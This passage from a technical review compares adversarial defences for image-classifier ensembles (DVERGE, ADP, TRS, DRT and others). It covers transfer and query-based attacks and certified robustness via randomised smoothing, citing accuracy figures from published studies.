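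The gains shrink as the attacker's substitute models improve. At a perturbation size of 0.03, the eight-member DVERGE ensemble is 65.0% accurate against attacks made with ordinary substitutes, 32.0% against attacks made with DVERGE substitutes, and 10.7% when the attacker has the ensemble's weights. At 0.05, its accuracy against attacks made with DVERGE substitutes is 3.8%.

DVERGE's training probably makes attacks from ordinary substitutes unusually weak against it. Its members start as ordinary networks and are then trained to resist images built from one another's features. Early in training, these are the same features that an ordinary substitute exploits. An attacker who repeats the whole procedure gets a substitute that relies less on those features, so its adversarial examples are more likely to exploit the weaknesses that remain.

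ADP shows the opposite pattern. Its ensembles did better against ADP substitutes than against ordinary ones (34.7% versus 20.9% for three members at 0.01). If ADP masks gradients, this makes sense, because the attacker has to compute gradients on the substitute, and a masked substitute produces poor adversarial examples. This does not help the defender, because the attacker can use an ordinary substitute instead.

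Adversarial training is still the stronger defence at larger perturbation limits. Against ordinary substitutes, eight-member DVERGE is seven points ahead at 0.01, roughly level at 0.02 and ten points behind at 0.03. DVERGE also has much higher clean accuracy (91.1% against 79.4%), so it could be the better choice for a service whose attackers have poor substitutes and can make only very small changes. Combining the two methods gave 85.0% clean accuracy and 76.8% at 0.03, both higher than adversarial training alone, but the combination was six points worse at 0.07.

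### TRS and the slope of the model

*TRS* follows a similar protocol, with three ordinary ensembles as substitutes and 18 attempts per picture. On CIFAR-10, TRS and DVERGE performed about equally at small limits. At a limit of 0.06, TRS kept more than 25% accuracy while every other ensemble in the comparison had less than 6%.

On MNIST, TRS kept over 85% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.4, while DVERGE, the next best, kept 20.2%. Much of that 85% depends on the attacker not having the model's weights. An attacker who had them brought the TRS ensemble down to 85.1% at a limit of only 0.15, using 50 steps of PGD. The substitute models were all ordinary ensembles, the kind that made DVERGE look more robust than it was, so the results don't show how TRS would fare against an attacker who copied its training.

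TRS penalises large gradients, which in effect lowers the model's Lipschitz constant, or maximum slope. This makes each member harder to fool, but it can also make attacks transfer more reliably between members. In the theory behind TRS, the lower bound on transfer rises as models become smoother, if everything else stays fixed, because a smooth model's gradient hardly changes direction between the original picture and the altered one. If the gradients of two smooth models are aligned at the original picture, they stay aligned along the attacker's whole path, whereas those of rougher models may diverge after a short distance.

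A lower slope therefore protects individual members but lets an attacker exploit any shared weakness more reliably. This supports controlling the angles between members' gradients as well as their lengths, as TRS does, although the length penalty produced most of TRS's measured white-box gain.

### Transfer between members is a poor guide

Developers often measure diversity by making adversarial examples on one member and trying them on another. Yang and colleagues did this for three-member ensembles at a perturbation limit of 0.03. In the DVERGE ensemble, only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. In the ADP ensemble, 60–70% did, even though ADP was designed to make members disagree. In the GAL ensemble, over 80% transferred between two of the three members.

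Low transfer between members doesn't guarantee low transfer from an outside model. If two members have loss gradients at right angles, small perturbations made to attack one don't transfer to the other. But an outside model that has learned a mixture of both members' features may have a gradient halfway between theirs. An attacker who knows nothing about either member can then step along that gradient and raise each member's loss at 71% of the rate that member's own gradient would give, just as a white-box attacker's combined step does.

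Yang and colleagues' ablations show how far apart the two measures can be. They varied the perturbation limit that DVERGE uses when it builds its training pictures, then attacked the ensembles from ordinary substitutes at 0.03:

- With three members and a training limit of 0.03, only 8–10% of examples transferred between members. The ensemble nevertheless had just 4.2% accuracy on outside examples.
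- Raising the training limit to 0.07 lowered transfer between members only slightly, to 3–6%, but raised accuracy on outside examples to 53.2%.
- With five members, a training limit of 0.07 left one pair badly exposed, with 79% of examples transferring in one direction and 48% in the other. Accuracy on outside examples still rose, from 57.2% at a training limit of 0.05 to 66.5%.

The choice of layer for DVERGE's features had a similar effect. Using late layers reduced transfer between members but also lowered accuracy on outside examples, from 50.7% with the first block of layers to 32.8% with the last.

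Part of DVERGE's resistance to transferred attacks therefore seems to come from stronger individual members, as with its white-box accuracy. Comparing DVERGE with a single network trained on the same perturbed images would help show how much the ensemble adds.

### An independent test with queries

In the tests so far, the attacker never asked the target anything. Mahmood, van Dijk, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, let the attacker use the target's answers to build the substitute. They tested nine defences, including ADP and Verma and Swami's error-correcting codes but not GAL, DVERGE or TRS. Their attacker has some of the training pictures and proceeds as follows:

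1. Discard the original labels and ask the target to classify each picture.
2. Train a small convolutional network on the target's answers.
3. Make new pictures by changing every pixel value by 0.1, in the direction that most affects the substitute's score for the class the target chose.
4. Ask the target to label these too, and retrain. Repeat for four rounds in total.
5. Run a white-box attack on the finished substitute and submit the results to the target.

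For comparison, a simpler attacker trains the same small network on all the original pictures and labels, without querying the model. The 2021 version of *Beware the Black-Box* gives the perturbation limit as 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each model classified correctly under the strongest of six attack methods, a version of PGD with momentum. The undefended model is a single ResNet-56, and the ADP ensemble consists of three ResNet-56 networks.

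| Attacker's access | Undefended | ADP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training data, no queries | 38.4 | 38.5 | +0.1 |
| Queries and 1% of the data | 79.3 | 73.1 | −6.2 |
| Queries and 25% | 59.7 | 41.2 | −18.5 |
| Queries and 50% | 42.6 | 22.7 | −19.9 |
| Queries and 75% | 39.2 | 17.6 | −21.6 |
| Queries and 100% | 25.9 | 14.7 | −11.2 |

ADP gave no protection against the attacker without queries, and against the others it did worse than a single ordinary network. With about 1,000 test images, chance could explain a difference of a few points, but not a 20-point difference. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, ADP stayed within three points of the undefended model under the same attack.

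Mahmood and colleagues say they have no adequate explanation for ADP's poor results on CIFAR-10. In the table, ADP and the single network did equally well until the attacker could send queries. An accurate target mostly returns labels the attacker already has for the training pictures, so the new information must come mainly from the altered pictures in step 3. The labels ADP returned for those may have revealed more about its weaknesses than the single network's did. Each row of results for a defence also comes from one trained model, so another ADP ensemble might do better or worse.

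Mahmood and colleagues' attacks were weak in other respects. Their substitute was one small network of a different design from the target. Yang and colleagues used substitute ensembles with the target's own architecture and tried 30 versions of every picture. At the same limit of 0.05, their attacks reduced both ordinary and ADP ensembles to 0% accuracy without sending any queries. A service can therefore seem safe from transfer attacks mainly because the substitute was a poor one.

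One ensemble in the study, BUZz, did resist these attacks; some of the same researchers had designed it. Each member applies its own secret transformation to the picture, and the system rejects the picture unless all members agree. Against the attacker with queries and all the data, the eight-member version beat the undefended network by 66.7 points, but it lost 17 points of clean accuracy. Its protection may come as much from rejection and secrecy as from diversity. Rejected pictures also give the attacker no label to train on.

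Mahmood and colleagues left out query-only attacks because small amounts of randomness can defeat them. That is a sensible reason to skip these attacks on the randomised defences in their study, but ADP is deterministic, so a query-only attack could have worked on it.

A natural next test would combine the two designs by having the attacker train a DVERGE ensemble on the outputs of the DVERGE ensemble under attack. This would show how much of the 32% accuracy at 0.03 depends on the attacker not querying the ensemble under attack.

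### Changed losses

Gradient masking is one of the main reasons that changed losses looked robust, and it doesn't protect against transfer attacks. An MMC network can give an attacker a gradient of exactly zero, but an attacker who makes adversarial pictures on an ordinary substitute network never computes that gradient. Whether those pictures fool the MMC network depends on where its decision boundary lies, which masking doesn't change. The label-smoothed network described earlier failed under an attack of this kind.

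Mahmood and colleagues found similar results for error-correcting codes, which also replace the usual softmax output. When the attacker could not query the model, the four-network version they tested was within half a point of the undefended model on CIFAR-10. Against an attacker with queries and three quarters of the training data, it classified 22.9% of the adversarial examples correctly, compared with 39.2% for the undefended model. It did better than the undefended model only against the attacker with 1% of the data, by 14 points. That attacker started with 500 pictures, too few to build a good substitute for either model.

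## Certified guarantees for diverse ensembles

A certificate, or proof of robustness within a stated limit, gives a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any later attack. ADP and the other early diverse ensembles had no certificates, as *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) points out. Later researchers certified ensembles, mostly with randomised smoothing.

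### Randomised smoothing

The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It replaces a classifier with a "smoothed" one that answers by a vote over noisy copies of the picture. With the usual settings, it works like this:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Classify them all and take the most common class as the candidate.
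2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a number p that the candidate's true vote share exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is one half or less, give no answer. Otherwise return the candidate with the certified radius

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. No perturbation with Euclidean length below R changes the smoothed classifier's prediction.

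Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the 100,000 noisy copies of a cat photograph are classified as "cat". Then p is about 0.897, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.265 and R is 0.63. The proof limits how much a perturbation can change the vote. A perturbation of length d shifts the noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, and for the worst possible base classifier the vote share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). This lower bound is 0.60 at d = 0.5, still a majority, and falls to one half at d = 0.63. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's gradients, so masking them can't inflate the result.

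Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies supports only p = 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Larger radii need more noise or more copies. More noise makes the pictures harder to classify, and the base network needs training on noisy pictures to classify them well.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) note in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that a smoothed classifier is already a kind of ensemble, because it combines predictions for many randomised inputs. Smoothing can also be applied to several networks if their outputs are first combined into a single classifier. The proof still holds, because it makes no assumptions about the classifier's internal structure.

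Other ways of combining certified models can fail. A cascade, for example, uses the first member that can certify its own answer. The first member may certify "cat" for one picture but fail to certify a nearby picture, which the second member may then certify as "dog". Mangal and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the certificates of such cascades are unsound for this kind of reason.

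### When an ensemble is certifiable

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, derived conditions for an ensemble to be robust. (The first author is not the Yang of the DVERGE paper.) Take an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities, and pick one wrong class. Let m be the members' average margin, the true-class probability minus the wrong-class probability, and let g be the average of the margins' gradients. If each member is β-smooth, the ensemble is robust within a Euclidean radius r when, for every wrong class,

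‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr

It cannot be robust within r unless ‖g‖ ≤ m/r + βr.

For linear members, β is zero, so the two conditions give the same radius, r = m/‖g‖. Three members with gradients of length 1 and an average margin of 0.6 are robust up to a radius of 0.6 if the gradients are aligned and 1.04 if they are at right angles. The second radius is √3 times the first, the same ratio as for the attacker who targets every member at once.

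Yang, Li and colleagues' theorem constrains the length of the average gradient. An ensemble can satisfy it with shorter gradients or more varied ones, and with only one member it becomes a condition on a single network. They therefore overstate the result when they describe diverse gradients and large margins as necessary and sufficient for a certifiably robust ensemble.

The sufficient condition also stops being useful at fairly small radii. Smoothing makes a member's probabilities β-smooth with β = 2/σ², and a margin can't exceed 1, so the right-hand side is negative once r passes 0.71σ. At the largest noise level used in the paper, σ = 1, the theorem gives no guarantee beyond a radius of 0.71. The paper's certificates come from randomised smoothing, and the theorem motivates a training loss.

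That loss, diversity-regularised training (DRT), adds the following for every pair of members that both classify a noisy training picture correctly:

ρ₁‖gᵢ + gⱼ‖ − ρ₂(mᵢ + mⱼ)

The margins and gradients compare the true class with each member's runner-up, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are weights. The first term, called the gradient diversity loss, also falls when the gradients get shorter. For example, two aligned gradients of length 1 have a sum of length 2. Making them perpendicular reduces the sum's length to 1.41, while halving their lengths without changing their directions reduces it to 1.

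### Certified accuracy with and without diversity training

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the percentage of test pictures that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Yang, Li and colleagues measured it for ensembles of three ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10. They also tested single members taken out of the DRT ensembles:

| Base training | Model | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
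|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Single network | 78.9 | 47.4 | 23.1 | 13.6 | 7.3 |
| Noise | Plain ensemble | 80.8 | 53.6 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| Noise | One DRT member | 81.4 | 56.2 | 33.6 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| Noise | DRT ensemble | 81.5 | 57.9 | 34.2 | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Noise and adversarial | Single network | 68.9 | 54.4 | 34.8 | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| Noise and adversarial | Plain ensemble | 71.8 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
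| Noise and adversarial | One DRT member | 72.4 | 57.8 | 38.1 | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Noise and adversarial | DRT ensemble | 72.6 | 60.2 | 39.5 | 30.3 | 20.3 |

DRT clearly raises certified accuracy. With noise training, it raises the ensemble's accuracy from 15.9% to 24.9% at a radius of 1.5. But one DRT member alone reaches 24.2%, which surprised Yang, Li and colleagues. Averaging three DRT members adds only 0.7 points, whereas averaging three ordinary networks adds 2.3. If DRT worked by making the members complement each other, averaging should help DRT members more than ordinary networks. With noise training, it helps them less at every radius in the table. When training also uses adversarial examples, the difference is smaller, and it reverses at a radius of 2.0.

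So most of the gain seems to come from stronger individual members, probably through smaller gradients and larger margins. Applying the same penalties to one network trained alone would test this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. The DRT members also had 150 epochs of further training, and the plain ensembles apparently had no equivalent.

The table also makes DRT look better than it is, because each figure comes from whichever setting did best at that radius. The noise-trained ensemble that scores 24.9% at radius 1.5 scores only 51.2% at radius zero, not the 81.5% in the table. A plain ensemble at the same noise level scores 69.4% at zero and 13.3% at 1.5. DRT therefore gets much of its improvement at large radii by giving up accuracy on clean images. It gives up less when training includes adversarial examples, scoring 56.4% at zero and 30.3% at 1.5, against 61.1% and 24.2%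 for the plain ensemble.

The same paper comes closest to a certified test of the original diversity methods. Yang, Li and colleagues added the ADP and GAL terms to noise training and smoothed the resulting ensembles. At a radius of 1.0, ADP scored 28.8% and GAL 27.6%, against 29.2% for plain averaging. At 1.5, they scored 16.8% and 15.4%, against 15.9%. GAL controls only the angles between gradients, so its lower scores are consistent with the *TRS* ablation, in which controlling angles alone did not help.

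### Averaging members that differ only by chance

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used no diversity term at all. Their members have the same architecture and training method and differ only in the random seed. They explain the benefit of averaging by variance. As the noise changes from copy to copy, so does the gap between the top class's logit and another class's, and the smoothed classifier loses a vote whenever the gap falls below zero. Averaging k members leaves the mean gap as it was but multiplies its variance by

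(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

where ζ is the correlation between the members' responses.

Suppose there is one rival class and the gap follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The vote share is then Φ(1) = 0.84, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.50, ignoring sampling error. If ζ is 0.5, three members raise the radius to 0.61 and ten raise it to 0.67, but it stays below 0.71 however many members are added. If ζ were zero, ten members would give a radius of 1.58.

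This explanation also depends on diversity, because averaging works only when the members differ. If the members are roughly linear over the range of the noise, ζ is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. In effect, the two papers disagree about whether members must be trained to differ or whether random seeds make them differ enough.

Different random seeds give an ensemble a fair amount of diversity. The table gives the average certified radius of ResNet-110s on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Consistency training penalises a network when its predictions vary between noisy copies of the same image.

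| Training | One network | Ten networks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| Noise and adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |

Averaging helps most when the individual networks are unstable. The DRT results show much the same pattern, since members that have already become more stable gain less from averaging.

Horváth and colleagues also combined networks trained with different methods. Combining one consistency-trained network with one adversarially trained network raised the average radius from 0.546, for the better of the two, to 0.572 at σ = 0.25. They conclude that such mixtures gain less than ensembles of similar networks, but they compare mixtures of two or three networks with ensembles of ten similar ones. The mixed pair gained 4.8%, while five smaller consistency-trained networks with different seeds gained 3.6%. Combining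 different training methods may therefore help, though the architectures don't match and one pair is weak evidence.

On present evidence, the certified gains come mainly from better members and ordinary averaging. No experiment here isolates a large gain from training members to disagree.

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, tested a newer source of diversity by training each of five members with a different amount of noise, and compared this with an ablation that gave every member the same amount. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, with members weighted by their own certified accuracy, varied noise raised certified accuracy from 15% to 20% at a radius of 1.0 and from 8% to 15% at 1.5. With a voting rule based on the geometric median of the members' predictions, varied noise did worse at most radii at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 0.5, it cut certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from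 25% to 17%. The gains at σ = 1 can't be attributed to disagreement alone, because members trained with extra noise may also be steadier at large radii.

### The cost of a certificate

Certifying a picture multiplies an ensemble's computation by the number of noisy copies of the picture it must classify. Horváth and colleagues needed 4.12 hours to certify 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with one ResNet-110, or about 30 seconds per picture, and 41.2 hours with ten, or about five minutes per picture.

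Using the same computation on one network helps less. With noise training, giving a single network a million copies instead of 100,000 raised its average radius only from 0.535 to 0.552, compared with 0.648 for the ensemble. With consistency training, the single network reached 0.752 and the ensemble 0.756, mostly because the extra copies made larger radii provable for the single network. The ensemble still did better at every radius that both could certify.

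Much of the computation can be avoided when the required radius is known beforehand. Horváth and colleagues begin with 100 copies and continue only if the result is unclear, and they stop evaluating members once the first five agree. For ten consistency-trained networks, this made certification between 10 and 67 times faster. Most of that speedup is also available to a single network.

In an earlier paper, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) reduced the number of evaluations per picture from 600,600 to 246,981 at σ = 0.25, with a small loss in average radius. Horváth and colleagues object that this work doesn't account for sampling error, so its figures describe average robustness and don't certify individual pictures with high confidence.

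### Changed losses

Some modified losses do have certified results. Consistency training gave a single network an average certified radius of 0.708, compared with 0.535 for noise training alone. MACER, which adds a term that directly rewards a larger certified radius, reached 0.668. Both methods compute their extra terms on noisy copies of the training images, so they constrain the network around each image as well as at it.

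None of these comparisons includes MMC. Nothing prevents someone from smoothing an MMC network, since the procedure needs only the predicted class, and there is some reason to expect a benefit if the network trains on noisy pictures. The average MMC loss over noisy copies of a picture is

½‖z̄ − μ_y‖² + ½ · (variance of z)

where z̄ is the average feature vector. The second term penalises features that move with the noise, which the original MMC loss left uncontrolled.

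### Euclidean certificates and per-pixel limits

The original claims for ADP, GAL and MMC concerned limits on the change to each pixel value, while these certificates concern the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a length of 55.4ε, so a certificate needs a radius of about 0.55 to cover a per-pixel limit of 0.01, and about 1.74 to cover 8/255.

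The smoothed ADP ensemble has a certified accuracy of 38.2% at a radius of 0.75. This guarantees at least 38.2% accuracy at a per-pixel limit of 0.01, where attacks fooled the original ADP ensemble on every image tried. Plain averaging scores 38.4% at the same radius, so the guarantee comes from the noise training and smoothing rather than from ADP. At a radius of 1.75, just enough to cover a per-pixel limit of 8/255, the best DRT ensemble scores 24.1% and its plain counterpart 19.6%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44% accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, but that is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, so it isn't directly comparable with the certified lower bounds.

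The original networks were trained without noise and were not smoothed, so the certificates neither confirm nor refute the developers' claims about them. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

The conversion gets worse as pictures get larger. For a standard ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor is 388 instead of 55.4. The largest radius that Yang, Li and colleagues report on ImageNet is 3.0, which covers a change of just under 2/255 per pixel. Their best ensemble certifies 23.4% of pictures at that radius.

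Some networks can be certified directly against perturbations with a per-pixel limit. Binghui Li and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Certified ℓ_∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model*, used networks whose outputs cannot change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If the true class leads by more than 2ε, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction. Averaging several such networks preserves this limit on output changes. Their ensemble significantly improved certified accuracy for small networks, but it also relied on the randomness of training to make its members differ.
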